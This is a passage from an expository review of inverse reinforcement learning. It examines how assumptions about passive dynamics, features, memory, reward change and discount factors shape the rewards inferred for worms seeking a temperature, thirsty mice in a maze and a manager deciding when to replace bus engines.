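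The map for starved worms had no diagonal band. The horizontal band remained, but desirability was now lower at 20°C than at surrounding temperatures. The team concluded that starved worms escape from 20°C by using temperature itself, not its rate of change.

They then studied worms with particular neurons genetically killed. Worms without AWC or ASI, two other pairs of neurons linked to temperature sensing, behaved much like normal fed worms and had similar maps. Worms without AFD headed for the cold. In their map, desirability rose steadily as temperature fell and didn't depend on dT.

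### What would an idle worm do?

Suppose Todorov's coin lands heads 27 per cent of the time and we want to infer what heads costs the agent. The inferred cost is 1 if the coin is fair when left alone. It is 0 if the coin naturally lands heads 27 per cent of the time, because then the agent isn't doing anything. It is 1.69 if the coin naturally lands heads two times in three, and −0.39, which is a reward, if it naturally lands heads one time in five.

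The worms pose the same problem. Their tracks reveal only the product of p and exp v. If the assumed passive probability of reaching a state is too high by a factor exp(g), the inferred desirability must be too low by the same factor to give the right product:

p exp(g) × exp(v − g) = p exp(v)

The inferred value of that state is therefore too low by g. A factor of 2 lowers it by ln 2, or 0.69, and a factor of 10 lowers it by 2.30. If the error is the same wherever the worm comes from, the inferred reward is also too low by g, because v(s) falls by g while the sum in the reward formula stays the same.

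Errors like this leave the predicted movements unchanged. The team used the fitted model to simulate worms starting at 15, 20 and 25°C, and most converged on temperatures around 20°C. This shows that the fitted policy reproduces the main behaviour, but it can't show that the passive dynamics were right, since the simulation uses the same product of p and exp v.

A model that leaves out passive dynamics still makes an implicit assumption about them. Dvijotham and Todorov show that maximum-entropy inverse reinforcement learning is equivalent to a linearly solvable model with uniform passive dynamics, in which an idle agent is equally likely to make any of its possible moves. They consider this a particular problem for physical systems, whose passive movement often has a structure that the agent can exploit.

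The inferred rewards also depend on the assumed noise. Dvijotham and Todorov (2012) observe in *Linearly Solvable Optimal Control* that the penalty for control is smaller when the passive dynamics are noisier. With Gaussian noise of width σ, shifting the average outcome by a distance δ carries a penalty of δ²/2σ², and the slope in value that produces this shift is δ/σ². If the assumed width is twice the true one, the inferred slope is a quarter of what it should be. Cross-validation gives some protection against this error, because the assumed noise also has to match how widely the movements scatter.

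An analyst who wrongly assumes that a worm's passive movement is persistent can infer a preference the worm doesn't have. Suppose a worm has no preferences, but its dT shrinks by a tenth at each step, apart from random variation, perhaps because it slows down after each burst of speed. An analyst who assumes that idle worms keep the same dT will infer that this one prefers a dT near zero. If the noise is Gaussian, the two accounts predict the same movements when the analyst's noise variance is 1/0.9 times the real one. In the analyst's account, a constant temperature (a dT of zero) is almost three times as desirable as a dT two standard deviations from zero. This would appear on the map as a horizontal band.

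The team made 1,000 artificial datasets by shuffling the worms' temperature records in a way that nearly preserved their autocorrelation, the tendency of each reading to resemble the ones before it, and fitted the model to each dataset. A steady drift of dT towards zero is part of the autocorrelation, so it should produce a band in the shuffled data as well. The real worms' diagonal and horizontal bands were both stronger than expected from the shuffled data (p < 0.001 for each), so a simple drift is unlikely to explain all of the horizontal band. Other features of idle movement might still contribute to it. For example, a worm stops when it makes a sharp turn, which brings dT to zero whatever the worm wants, and shuffling may not preserve those stops.

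A better check would be to measure idle movement. *Corollary discharge promotes a sustained motor state in a neural circuit* reports that worms on a temperature gradient lengthen their runs in favourable directions, but that without one they don't evidently adjust run length or heading. *Persistent thermal input controls steering behavior in Caenorhabditis elegans* (Ikeda, Matsumoto and Izquierdo, 2021) uses data from plates without a gradient in some of its simulations. An analyst could lay an imaginary gradient over such tracks, compute the T and dT each worm would have felt, and use the results as the passive dynamics. This baseline would be imperfect, because a worm on a uniform plate may still be looking for food, but it wouldn't come from the behaviour the analyst is trying to explain. *Value-complexity tradeoff explains mouse navigational learning* takes a similar approach with mice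 that have to find a platform. It defines their default actions as those of a naive mouse that doesn't know where the platform is.

### One feature or two?

To test their choice of features, the team refitted the model to the fed worms' data with temperature (T) as the only feature and compared the two versions' predictions on held-out data. The version with both T and its rate of change predicted the next state better (p = 0.0002). They concluded that fed worms use both.

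This is good evidence that T alone is not enough to predict what a fed worm does next. It is less clear whether the worm acts on dT. A worm that is warming now will probably still be warming a moment later, whatever it wants, and the two-feature model's passive dynamics use dT to capture this persistence. The paper doesn't specify whether the one-feature version kept dT in its passive dynamics. If it didn't, it may have predicted worse only because it left out the persistence of the worm's movement. A cleaner comparison would give both versions the same passive dynamics and vary only the inputs to the value function.

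The reward may not depend on dT even if the value function does. At 18°C, warming brings a worm closer to 20°C, so a worm that cares only about temperature will value warming more than cooling. Above 20°C it will value cooling more. We should therefore expect the diagonal band from a forward-looking worm whose reward depends on T alone. The horizontal band is harder to explain this way because it extends to temperatures away from 20°C. The team suggest that it reflects exploration, with worms following lines of constant temperature in case there is more food elsewhere. But the state has no record of where a worm has already looked, so this model gives no way to distinguish a worm that is exploring from one that simply likes a constant temperature.

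By this reasoning, the maps without a diagonal band are the odd ones. A starved worm that dislikes 20°C, senses dT and looks ahead should value warming when it is just above 20°C and cooling when it is just below. If its value depends only on T, the reward formula gives, apart from the effect of noise,

r(T, dT) ≈ v(T) − v(T + dT Δt)

where Δt is the length of a time step. This reward is negative whenever the worm is moving towards a temperature that it values more. It would be strange for a worm to dislike going where it wants to go. It seems more likely that starved worms don't use dT to plan their escape, as the team concluded, but then the model is wrong to assume that they plan with both features. The surviving horizontal band suggests that they still respond to dT in some way. The team report the comparison between one and two features only for fed worms, so their conclusion about starved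 worms rests on the shape of the map.

The worms without AFD raise the same difficulty. Killing a sensory neuron most obviously changes what a worm can detect, and the team suggest that these worms may be unable to tell whether warming or cooling is favourable. The model assumes that every worm senses dT, so it can represent a lost sense only as a change in values. *The role of the AFD neuron in C. elegans thermotaxis analyzed using femtosecond laser ablation* (Chung, Clark and colleagues, 2006) describes a theory in which AFD is part of a warm-seeking mechanism that balances a cold-seeking one. On that theory, a worm without AFD seeks the cold because it has lost what counteracted its existing cold-seeking, not because it has acquired a new preference.

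The ablations strengthen the case for including dT, because killing a neuron that detects dT removed the dependence on it. They also show why recordings from neurons aren't enough to decide whether to include it. Yamaguchi and colleagues note that AWC is also known to sense changes in temperature, yet killing it made little difference to the map. A neuron's response shows that information is available to the worm, but the worm may not use it for the behaviour in question.

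The comparison between one and two features also couldn't show whether T was the right way to describe temperature. All the worms had grown up at 20°C, so a preference for 20°C and a preference for the temperature of upbringing fit the data equally well. The two would lead to different behaviour in worms raised at other temperatures. In *Corollary discharge promotes a sustained motor state in a neural circuit*, worms raised at 25°C moved towards the warm end of a gradient from 19 to 23°C, as a preference for the temperature of upbringing predicts. Neural recordings also support this preference. *Tachykinin-like NLP-58 signaling through TKR-1 modulates thermotaxis behavior in Caenorhabditis elegans* notes that the temperature at which AFD becomes active depends on the cultivation temperature.

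T and dT may also be too few features. Ikeda and colleagues model AFD's activity as a weighted sum of temperatures over the previous 100 seconds, and their simulated worms steer by changes that last longer than a single head swing. Worms with the same T and dT but different recent histories could therefore behave differently, and the difference would appear as noise in a model with only those two features.

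### Steeper plates and sharper turns

*An Algorithmic Perspective on Imitation Learning* (2018) warns that a value function, unlike a reward, may be usable only under dynamics similar to those it was estimated under. The three kinds of plate covered different temperatures, but all had a gradient of about 0.45°C per centimetre. On a steeper plate, the same wriggle would change dT by more, so the passive noise would be wider and the old desirability map might give wrong predictions. The inferred reward might still apply, but only if the original passive dynamics were accurate enough to separate the reward from the worm's way of moving.

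Yamaguchi and colleagues compare the inferred strategy with others that would also bring a worm to 20°C. The worm could respond to temperature alone, or it could switch abruptly at 20°C from preferring warming to preferring cooling (bang-bang control). An earlier computational model of these worms used a bang-bang rule. Yamaguchi and colleagues instead interpret the diagonal band as proportional-derivative control, in which the response depends on both the distance from the target temperature and the rate of temperature change. The smoothness assumption biases the result somewhat towards this interpretation, because penalising differences between neighbouring cells blurs an abrupt switch into a gradual one. Cross-validation limits this blurring but doesn't remove it.

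The earlier model also relied on sharp turns, which the new method largely missed. Worms alternate between long runs, in which they change direction slightly, and brief sharp turns. The runs supplied far more data, and the team acknowledge that their method recovered the strategy for shallow turns but not for sharp ones. They found no relation between desirability and the rate of sharp turns. Yet the review *Receptor Guanylyl Cyclases in Sensory Processing* describes movement towards cooler temperatures as a biased random walk, in which an animal can make progress just by turning less often when heading the right way. Two worms with the same goal could therefore have different desirability maps if one steered to 20°C and the other got there mainly by timing its sharp turns.

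## Mice in a labyrinth: whether the reward may change and what the mouse remembers

Yamaguchi and colleagues assumed that a worm's reward stayed the same for the whole hour. That assumption is harder to believe for a mouse that spends a night drinking, wandering about and going home. *Mice in a labyrinth show rapid learning, sudden insight, and efficient exploration* (Rosenberg, Zhang, Perona and Meister, 2021) described such mice. Several teams have since inferred rewards from that study's recordings, making different assumptions about whether a mouse's reward can change and how much the mouse remembers.

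The labyrinth is shaped like a tree. The corridor forks at the entrance, and every branch keeps forking until there are 64 dead ends, each six moves from the entrance. The 63 junctions and 64 dead ends make 127 places, or nodes. Two groups of ten mice moved freely through the maze in the dark for seven hours, with the home cage at the entrance. One group was short of water, and one dead end in its maze had a port that gave water at most once every 90 seconds. The other group was not short of water and had no port.

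### Ninety seconds without water

A mouse that has just drunk gains nothing by staying at the port, so it leaves. If the analyst's states record only the mouse's location, they don't distinguish a port that is ready to give water from one that has just given it. The analyst then has to use a single fixed reward for being at the port to explain both why the mouse runs there and why it leaves.

For example, suppose a mouse at the junction next to the port turns towards the port 95 per cent of the time when water is available, and 5 per cent of the time when it has drunk in the last 90 seconds. Under softmax choice with a noise scale of 1, turning towards the port is worth ln 19, or 2.94, more than turning away in the first case and 2.94 less in the second. If both cases are equally common, an analyst who ignores the timing finds that the mouse turns towards the port half the time, and concludes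 that it doesn't care about water.

An analyst who lets the reward change can fit both rates, but has to describe a mouse that wants water and then, after one drink, wants just as strongly to avoid the port. A third analyst keeps the reward fixed and adds the time since the last drink to the state, so her mouse wants water all along and knows when the port is empty.

If the third analyst counts whole seconds from 0 to 90, she needs 127 × 91 = 11,557 states, which is not many for a computer. She also needs to assume that the mouse can tell when 90 seconds have passed, or has at least learned that the port doesn't give a reward twice in a row. None of the models below includes this clock.

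The mouse may really be less thirsty after a drink. Refilling the port at once would help to separate the two explanations, since a mouse that leaves only because the port is empty would then stay.

### A want that fades

Ashwood, Jha and Pillow (2022), in *Dynamic Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Characterizing Animal Behavior*, let the reward change gradually. They wrote the reward at time t as a weighted sum of a few fixed maps:

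r(s, t) = Σ αₖ(t) uₖ(s)

Each map uₖ gives every node a number, and its weight αₖ(t) drifts over time. The model penalises large changes in a weight from one step to the next. It assumes that the mouse has no memory and that its reward depends only on its location and the time since the trip began. The team chose the discount factor, the number of maps and the amount of drift by testing which values best predicted held-out trips. The model has no separate noise scale, so if all the weights shrink together, the mouse may want everything less or may be choosing more randomly.

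The model assumes that the weights change over time in the same way on every trip, so the team needed similar trips. They used a clustering algorithm to select 200 by the thirsty mice and 207 by the other mice, recorded in one-second steps. This also removed roughly the first 25 trips by each mouse, when it was still learning the maze.

Two reward maps were enough for the thirsty mice, one with a high reward at the water port and one with a high reward at home. The weight on the water map started high and fell while the weight on the home map rose, and after about six seconds home was the more rewarding place. The model predicted held-out trips much better than two models with a fixed reward.

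Ashwood and colleagues attribute the change to satiation and fatigue, but six seconds is a short time for a mouse to tire. A mouse passing one node per second would reach the port in about that time. The selected trips are only about 20 steps long, so a mouse could drink at most once on each. The falling weight on water may therefore reflect when mice typically reached the port and could get no more water from it.

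### A want that switches

In *Multi-intention Inverse Q-learning for Interpretable Behavior Representation*, Zhu, De La Crompe and colleagues (2023) assumed instead that a mouse switches abruptly between modes, each with its own fixed reward. The probability of the next mode depends only on the present one, so the mouse doesn't remember how long it has been in a mode or where it has been. Within a mode, the reward can depend on both the node and the action. The team set the discount factor to 0.99.

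They used the same selected trips as Ashwood and colleagues, so the two models' scores can be compared. The switching model predicted held-out trips better for both groups of mice. For the thirsty mice, it performed best with two modes (after a penalty for extra parameters), which the team called "thirsty" and "tired". In the thirsty mode, a mouse heads straight for the port, and in the tired mode, it goes to the entrance and stays there. The team concluded that a mouse's intentions probably change in steps rather than smoothly.

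The comparison doesn't isolate that assumption, because the switching model also lets each mouse change modes at its own time, whereas the fading model puts all the mice on one timetable. Suppose ten mice each lose interest in water the moment they drink, the first at six seconds, the second at seven, and so on up to fifteen. The share still heading for water falls by ten percentage points every second, even though each mouse changed abruptly. A model with a shared timetable can capture only this average decline. When Zhu and colleagues averaged their own model's modes over all 200 trips, the thirsty mode faded gradually too.

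To test the fading model fairly on simulated data, they allowed its weights to change much faster, but this made little difference. We should expect this if the problem is that the weights have to change at the same time on every trip, since allowing faster changes doesn't remove that constraint.

The switching model had other advantages. Its rewards could depend on actions, and the team fitted it from ten random starting points and kept the version that scored best on the test data. In the simulation, it outperformed the fading model even when both had only one mode, so switching could not explain the difference. Zhu and colleagues suggest that their method of solving for the reward is more accurate, which may also explain part of the gain on real mice.

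### A reward for leaving the port

The selected trips leave out most of what a mouse does in seven hours. Ke, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Switching Rewards and History Dependency*, cut the thirsty mice's recordings into 238 trajectories of 500 steps each, without first selecting similar ones. Each step is a visit to a node, so the model doesn't use the time between visits.

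They made two changes to the switching model. The probability of switching modes can depend on where the mouse is, so that reaching the port can trigger a switch, and the reward can depend on the previous node as well as the current one. They set the discount factor to 0.95 and assumed that the mice planned well, since Rosenberg and colleagues had found that they took the shortest route to the port within the first hour.

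The team settled on three modes, for water, home and exploration. In water mode, reaching the port brings a high reward wherever the mouse comes from. In exploration mode, the rewards on a scale from 0 to 1 are 1.0 for leaving the port, 0.7 for arriving from elsewhere and 0.4 for staying there. Ke and colleagues point out that this fits the 90-second rule, because a mouse that has reached the port has good reason to leave.

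The previous node is not much of a memory, however. If r(s, s⁻) is the reward for being at s after coming from s⁻, the value of an action at s is

Q = r(s, s⁻) + γ E[V(s′, s)]

The first term is the same for every action, so it cannot affect the mouse's choice. The second depends only on where the mouse is and where it goes next, so a mouse with this reward doesn't need to remember the previous node. In effect, the second change lets the reward depend on moves, such as leaving the port, instead of only on places.

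Ke and colleagues found that adding the previous node improved predictions on held-out data, and concluded that mice take at least two locations into account. But a mouse that doesn't remember earlier nodes could produce the same improvement if its reward depends on its moves. The versions with three and four nodes provide better evidence of memory, because in them an earlier node can affect the mouse's choice. These versions predicted better still, while the modes and the averaged reward maps stayed much the same. Ke and colleagues suggest that a mouse may rely on its recent path because it doesn't know the whole maze. If so, this counts against another of the model's assumptions, that the mouse plans as if it knew where every move leads.

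In the two-node version, the mode is the only lasting record of a drink. Once the mouse has left the port, the model can therefore represent the mouse's knowledge that the port is empty only as a change in what the mouse wants. The mode also tracks the time since the last drink poorly. If a mouse had a constant 1 in 90 chance of returning to water mode each second, then about 40 per cent of the time it would return within 45 seconds, while the port is certain to be empty.

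The discount factor adds to the problem. Ke and colleagues use 0.95 per step, which makes a drink 90 steps away worth only 1 per cent of a drink now. At Zhu and colleagues' 0.99, it is worth 40 per cent. Even with a clock, the modelled mouse in Ke and colleagues' study would have had little reason to plan for the next drink.

### A network that remembers

In *Probabilistic Recurrent Intention Switching Model*, Sheng, Zhu and Boedecker (2026) let memory affect the switching between modes but not the rewards, which depend only on the present node and action. A small recurrent neural network, which keeps a running summary of its past inputs, takes in each node and action and outputs a weight for each of three modes. The modeller therefore doesn't have to decide in advance how much history matters. In principle, the network could learn to count the steps since the last visit to the port, but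 not the seconds.

The team used the same 238 trajectories and reported a test log-likelihood of −0.65, against −0.73 for Ke and colleagues' two-node model. If these figures are natural logarithms per step, as their size suggests, the new model typically gave the mouse's actual move a probability of 52 per cent, compared with 48 per cent for the older one.

These scores cannot be compared with those of the two earlier models, which come from different data:

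| Model | How the reward changes | What the reward depends on | Discount factor | Thirsty mice's data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ashwood and colleagues | Gradually, on a shared timetable | Node | Chosen by held-out fit | 200 similar trips in one-second steps |
| Zhu and colleagues | Abruptly, depending on the present mode | Node and action | 0.99 | The same 200 trips |
| Ke and colleagues | Abruptly, depending on the mode and the node | Present and previous node | 0.95 | 238 stretches of 500 node visits |
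| Sheng and colleagues | Through a network that reads the history | Node and action | 0.97 | The same 238 stretches |

The same model would probably score better on short, similar trips than on long, varied trajectories, because similar trips are easier to predict. Ashwood and colleagues also give their scores in bits, which makes the numbers 1.44 times as large as they would be with natural logarithms.

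The comparison between −0.65 and −0.73 is fairer, but it has two weaknesses. One is that Sheng and colleagues used the two-node version, even though Ke and colleagues had already found that their three- and four-node versions predicted better.

The other is that the network's input at each step includes the action the mouse takes at that step. Suppose a mouse turns left or right at random, and a model has one mode for left and one for right. A forecast made without seeing the turn gives each direction a probability of a half and scores ln 0.5, or about −0.69. But a network that receives the turn as input can select the matching mode and score close to 0. Sheng and colleagues don't give a formula for their test score, so it is unclear whether it benefits from this. Ke and colleagues' score does not benefit, because it weights the modes using only earlier steps.

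### What a better score supports

A held-out score tests a model's rewards, switching rule, memory and behavioural model together. Sheng and colleagues' experiments show how much the switching rule can matter. With three modes and the same type of reward, their recurrent network scored −0.65, a related design scored −0.63, and a transformer, another kind of network, scored −0.87. A model with only one mode also scored −0.87.

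They also tried a version in which the probability of each mode depends explicitly on the previous mode. In preliminary tests it predicted about as well, but its reward maps were harder to interpret. An analyst would infer different goals for the mice from each version and couldn't use the prediction scores to choose between them.

Even in a simulation with known rewards, the model that best predicted behaviour did not always infer the policy closest in value to the true one. Sheng and colleagues simulated an agent that heads for a goal but becomes more likely to give up each time it hits a barrier. Their model predicted the agent's behaviour best, but a model with a single fixed reward had a slightly smaller error in value for the agent's pursuit of the goal (2.06 against 2.40). Their model had the smaller error for giving up (5.60 against 6.74).

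This gap between prediction and reward arises because Zhu and colleagues and Sheng and colleagues both allow a separate reward for every action at every node. As in the two-place world, some reward will then fit any policy, whatever the discount factor. The held-out score can therefore test the policy in each mode and the switching between modes, but not the reward. Rewards that differ only by potential shaping fit equally well, and the usual least-squares routine chooses among them by a convention not based on anything about mice, which is that the rewards at each node average zero.

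In Ashwood and colleagues' model, the reward depends only on the node. This rules out some policies, so their score is a slightly stronger test of the reward, but it still tests the reward together with the discount factor and the shared timetable.

### A map drawn by hand

Nobody knows the mice's true rewards, so there is no obvious way to check an inferred reward map. Wang, Ke and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Reusable Behavioral Motifs for Continuous Animal Behavior Modeling*, compared their inferred map with one they had built by hand.

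Their model describes behaviour as a mixture of reusable patterns called motifs, which it learns by breaking the maze's transition probabilities into simpler factors. The reward for a move is a weighted sum of its motifs:

r(s, a) = Σ wᵢ φᵢ(s, a)

Here φᵢ is a motif and wᵢ is its weight. Only the weights change from mode to mode. The team needs the discount factor only at the last step, when it converts the policy weights into reward weights.

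In the maze, the team used 127 motifs, as many as there are nodes. Since every move leads to one node, each destination can have its own motif. The motifs therefore put almost no limit on the reward, except that it depends on where a move leads. Most motifs mattered mainly in one mode, so the mice's behaviour in the maze only weakly supports the idea that they reuse motifs across goals.

Wang and colleagues took the division of the mice's behaviour into water-seeking, home-seeking and exploration from an earlier model, so they didn't infer when the mice changed modes. They inferred a reward for each mode and treated these rewards as the "ground truth" for their own model because, they said, the rewards generate behaviour close to that of the mice, but many other rewards would do the same.

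They then built a map they called "perfect", which rewards water-seeking only at the port, home-seeking only at the home cage, and exploration by the same small amount everywhere. The motif model's rewards and the "ground truth" each correlated with this map at about 0.4. The team concluded that their model had recovered the most prominent part of the truth.

This doesn't follow from the two correlations. If two maps each correlate at 0.4 with a third, their correlation with each other can be anywhere from −0.68 to 1. A direct comparison would be more informative. The maps do look alike in the most obvious places, with high rewards near the port in one mode and near home in another.

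The hand-built map also fixes in advance what the study was meant to find out. It places reward only at the port for a mouse seeking water, and equally at every node for an exploring mouse, which describes aimless wandering rather than a search for anything.

Correlation with a hand-built reward map can give a lower score to a map that explains the behaviour equally well. Wang and colleagues' map for water-seeking has high values along the route to the port and at the port itself. The mice may enjoy the route, or potential shaping may have spread the port's reward back along it. In the second case, the map would lead to the same choices as the hand-built one but correlate less closely with it.

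### Water, home and everything else

In all of these models, thirsty mice are drawn sometimes to the port and sometimes to the entrance. Ke and colleagues recovered both locations without specifying either in their model. The attraction to both places appears with gradual and abrupt changes in reward, different discount factors and different kinds of memory, because it depends mainly on where the mice go. The models differ in how they explain why a mouse stops seeking water: in one its thirst fades, in another it gets tired, and in a third it starts to value leaving.

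The reward inferred for home is uncertain because a mouse can pass through home without wanting to be there. In Ke and colleagues' data, home is the node at the centre of the maze, which a mouse must cross to get from one half to the other. From any dead end, 32 of the other 63 are in the opposite half, so a mouse that picked its next dead end at random would cross home about half the time. Ke and colleagues acknowledge that mice sometimes cross this node on the way to somewhere else.

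Whether exploration appears as a separate mode depends most on the analysts' choices. In the thirsty mice, it appears only in the long recordings. Ashwood and colleagues and Zhu and colleagues found it only in the mice that had plenty of water, probably because both groups had selected the thirsty mice's trips for their similarity.

The number of modes was partly a matter of judgement. When Ke and colleagues allowed a fourth mode, their model split exploration into two modes with similar maps, so they kept three for simplicity. Sheng and colleagues' score kept improving as they added modes, from −0.65 with three to −0.52 with six, but they also kept three, partly to compare their model with the earlier one.

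The meaning of exploration also varies. In Ashwood and colleagues' map, home has a very low reward and one node close to it has a very high one, which fits a mouse that wants to leave home better than one that wants to see new places. A mouse seeking novelty should lose interest in a node after visiting it, but a fixed map cannot represent that. Zhu and colleagues found that a mouse in exploring mode is more likely to switch to being tired at the next step than to keep exploring. Each step lasts one second, so the average bout of exploring lasts less than two seconds.

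For an exploring mouse, Ke and colleagues infer a substantial reward for reaching the water port, whereas Wang and colleagues infer a lower reward near the port than elsewhere. Wang and colleagues suggest that the mouse's interest in water is temporarily suppressed. But they excluded trips to water and home from what they counted as exploration, so few visits to the port would have remained. A mouse that was still thirsty but knew that the port was empty would also stay away from it.

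## Replacing bus engines: how far ahead the decision-maker looks

Most of the teams that modelled the thirsty mice fixed a discount factor before inferring any rewards. Economists usually do the same, and a well-known study of a bus garage shows how much can depend on it. *Optimal Replacement of GMC Bus Engines* (Rust, 1987) inferred the costs that guided Harold Zurcher, the superintendent of maintenance at the city bus company in Madison, Wisconsin, in deciding whether to replace a bus's engine. Rust fitted the same records twice, once assuming that Zurcher cared about the future almost as much as the present, and once assuming that he ignored the future.

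### Harold Zurcher's decision

The state is the number of miles a bus has run since its last new engine, which Rust divided into 90 bands of 5,000 miles. Each month Zurcher either keeps the engine or replaces it. In the main version of the model, the rewards are

r(x, keep) = −θx

r(x, replace) = −P

where x is the mileage band, θ is the amount by which the monthly running cost rises from one band to the next, and P is the cost of a replacement, after which the mileage starts again from zero. The running cost includes maintenance, fuel and insurance, plus whatever Zurcher thinks the company loses in goodwill when a bus breaks down. Rust had no maintenance bills or records of breakdowns, so he inferred the total from Zurcher's decisions.

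Zurcher supplied records for 162 buses from December 1974 to May 1985. Rust estimated the costs from the newest 104, which gave him 8,156 monthly decisions. Across the whole fleet, engines lasted about five years and a little over 200,000 miles on average, but Zurcher replaced one at about 82,000 miles and another at 387,000. No single mileage limit could produce that spread, so Rust assumed that Zurcher also responded to costs missing from the records, such as a driver's report that a bus was running smoothly, or a month when the workshop had no free bay. He gave these hidden costs a Gumbel distribution, which leads to softmax choice. He also assumed that Zurcher had rational expectations about mileage.

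### Steep costs or a long view

These are the results for the 67 newest buses:

| | γ = 0.9999 | γ = 0 |
|---|---|---|
| Replacement cost, in units of noise | 11.7 | 8.3 |
| Rise in monthly running cost per 5,000 miles, in units of noise | 0.005 | 0.110 |
| The same rise in dollars | $3.75 | $126 |
| Log-likelihood of the replacement decisions | −132.4 | −134.7 |

Choices alone can't determine the noise scale, but Rust knew that a replacement cost $9,499 on these buses, so he could convert the estimated rise in running costs into dollars. He did this for the far-sighted version and got $3.75 (the printed estimates imply about $3.90). The same conversion gives $126 for the short-sighted version. The two versions fit almost equally well, but running costs rise more than thirty times as fast in the short-sighted one.

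In the far-sighted version, a bus that has run 300,000 miles on one engine costs $225 a month more to run than a bus with a new engine. Both buses gain miles at the same rate, so the gap stays the same until the old engine is replaced, and after 42 months it adds up to the price of a replacement. A far-sighted manager weighs that price against years of savings. A manager with γ at 0 counts only this month's saving, so he will replace engines about as often only if that saving is very large. At $126 per band, the old bus costs about $7,500 a month more to run than the new one.

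As in the two-place world, changing the rewards can make up for a lower γ. Here, each month's running cost has to include the future cost of having an older engine.

The future cost doesn't rise in a straight line, however. Zurcher will probably replace a very old engine soon, so a few thousand more miles on it won't cost him extra for long. A short-sighted manager would therefore make exactly the same choices as a far-sighted one only if his running costs climbed steeply and then levelled off. If they rise in a straight line instead, his choices are close to the far-sighted manager's at ordinary mileages but differ at high ones. For the 37 older buses in the sample, the far-sighted version predicts that Zurcher replaces about 7 per cent of engines a month at 450,000 miles, while the short-sighted version predicts over 20 per cent. Very few buses got beyond 300,000 miles, so the records provide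 little evidence about which is right.

### Was Zurcher myopic?

For the newest buses, the gap in log-likelihood means that Zurcher's decisions are about 11 times as probable under the far-sighted version as under the myopic one. A test of the hypothesis that he was myopic gives p = 0.029 for these buses, 0.053 for the older ones and 0.0004 for all 104 together. (Rust's table prints 0.0035 for the full set, but his test statistic implies 0.0004.) Rust concluded that the data reject myopia. Ferrall (2023) repeated the analysis in *Was Harold Zurcher Myopic After All?* and found a small error in how the original program coded mileage in months when an engine was replaced. Correcting it left the test results essentially unchanged.

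Both analyses assume that running costs rise in a straight line. Rust also tried other curves, and the advantage of the far-sighted version depends heavily on which one he used. For all 104 buses, the log-likelihoods are:

| Shape of the running-cost curve | Free numbers in the curve | γ = 0.9999 | γ = 0 | Advantage of foresight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hyperbolic (gets steeper) | 1 | −305.6 | −325.7 | 20.1 |
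| Straight line | 1 | −300.3 | −306.6 | 6.4 |
| Square root (levels off) | 1 | −299.3 | −302.7 | 3.4 |
| Quadratic | 2 | −297.9 | −299.3 | 1.4 |
| Cubic | 3 | −296.5 | −296.4 | −0.1 |
| Any shape | 90 | −261.6 | −261.6 | 0 |

Of the three one-number curves, the short-sighted model fits worst with the one that gets steeper and best with the square root. This is as expected, because explaining the records with a short-sighted manager requires costs that level off. With a cubic curve, the short-sighted model fits very slightly better than the far-sighted one, and with an unrestricted curve the two fit equally well. The test for myopia therefore also tests the assumed cost curve. Rust's statistical tests could not reject any of the simple curves in favour of the unrestricted one, so the records don't single out the straight line.

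The test also assumes that, given the mileage, the hidden costs in one month are independent of those in the month before. That would be false if, for example, Zurcher knew of a fault that persisted for months. Rust checked this by adding the previous month's decision to the model, where it should have no effect if the assumption is true. The far-sighted version of the model clearly failed this check for the newest buses and for all the buses together, but passed it for the 37 older ones. For that older group, the evidence against myopia falls just short of the usual 5 per cent threshold.

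The better evidence against a myopic Zurcher comes from outside the replacement records. It is hard to believe that a bus with an old engine costs $7,500 a month more to run, and Rust used this as a reason to rule out a γ of 0. He also asked Zurcher which replacement curve best described his decisions. Zurcher chose the curves that level off at 7 or 8 per cent a month after 350,000 miles, and said that maintenance costs rise very slowly with mileage. His account of the costs could be wrong, but it is direct evidence about them, and maintenance bills could have confirmed it.

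This evidence rules out complete myopia but is consistent with a wide range of discount factors. When Rust changed γ from 0.9999 to 0.98, the fit and the estimated costs hardly changed. A monthly factor of 0.9999 corresponds to an annual interest rate of about 0.1 per cent, and 0.98 to about 27 per cent. Zurcher waits longer to replace an engine if the replacement cost is higher or if γ is lower, so it is very difficult to estimate both.

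The choice between the two versions matters for predicting what Zurcher would do at a different engine price. Rust calculated how many engines a year Zurcher would buy under each version. The predictions match at the actual price because he had fitted both versions to the same decisions. The short-sighted version predicts many more replacements than the far-sighted one if engines become cheaper, and many fewer if they become more expensive. A far-sighted manager has less reason to hurry to buy after a lasting price cut, since engines will still be cheap next year. Engine prices had barely changed during the study, so past purchases couldn't show which prediction was better.

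### A change that matters only later

If every mileage band can have its own running cost, there is one unknown cost for each replacement rate, and the replacement rates cannot also determine γ. Rust therefore called the discount factor "nonparametrically unidentified", so analysts usually fix γ in advance. Rawat and Rust trace the general non-identification result to several papers, including one by Rust in 1994 and one by Thierry Magnac and David Thesmar in 2002.

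To estimate γ instead, an analyst needs something that changes the future but not the present payoff. A manager who ignores the future won't respond to such a change, and a more patient manager will respond more. According to Rawat and Rust, Jaap Abbring and Øystein Daljord showed in 2020 that suitable restrictions on rewards can identify the discount factor if the agent has rational expectations.

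Suppose each bus in a garage has a known retirement date, and the manager has one chance to replace its engine. A new engine saves S in running costs for every month that the bus stays in service. Under softmax choice with a noise scale of 1, the log odds that he replaces the engine are

- S − P for a bus in its last month
- S + γS − P for a bus with one more month to run
- S + γS + γ²S − P for a bus with two more months to run

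The first extra month raises the log odds by γS and the second by γ²S. Dividing the second rise by the first gives γ, so the analyst doesn't need to know S or P.

If the manager replaces 10 per cent of engines in the first group, 21.5 per cent in the second and 38.1 per cent in the third, the log-odds of replacement rise by 0.90 and then by 0.81, so γ is 0.9. If the manager replaces 30 per cent in the third group instead, the second rise is only 0.45 and γ is 0.5. A myopic manager would replace 10 per cent in every group.

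The method needs a lot of data because the estimate of γ is sensitive to small errors in the percentages. Rounding them to 10, 22 and 38 would lower the estimate from 0.9 to 0.83. The method also assumes that the retirement date does not affect the present payoff. A manager might hate putting a new engine in a bus that is about to be scrapped, regardless of the financial return. Part of the first rise would then come from that dislike, and the estimate of γ would be too low.

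### Several people who want the same thing

Another approach is to observe several agents who share a reward but differ in patience. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Multiple Planning Horizons* (Yao, Pan and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of intensive-care staff who take patients off ventilators. Some do it sooner than others, perhaps because they focus more on immediate changes in the patient's condition.

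With only one agent, the reward can make up for a wrong discount factor. Suppose the agent receives the reward r(s) on reaching state s, and an analyst assumes a discount factor γ′ when the true one is γ. She can still reproduce every choice with the reward

r′(s) = r(s) + (γ − γ′)V(s)

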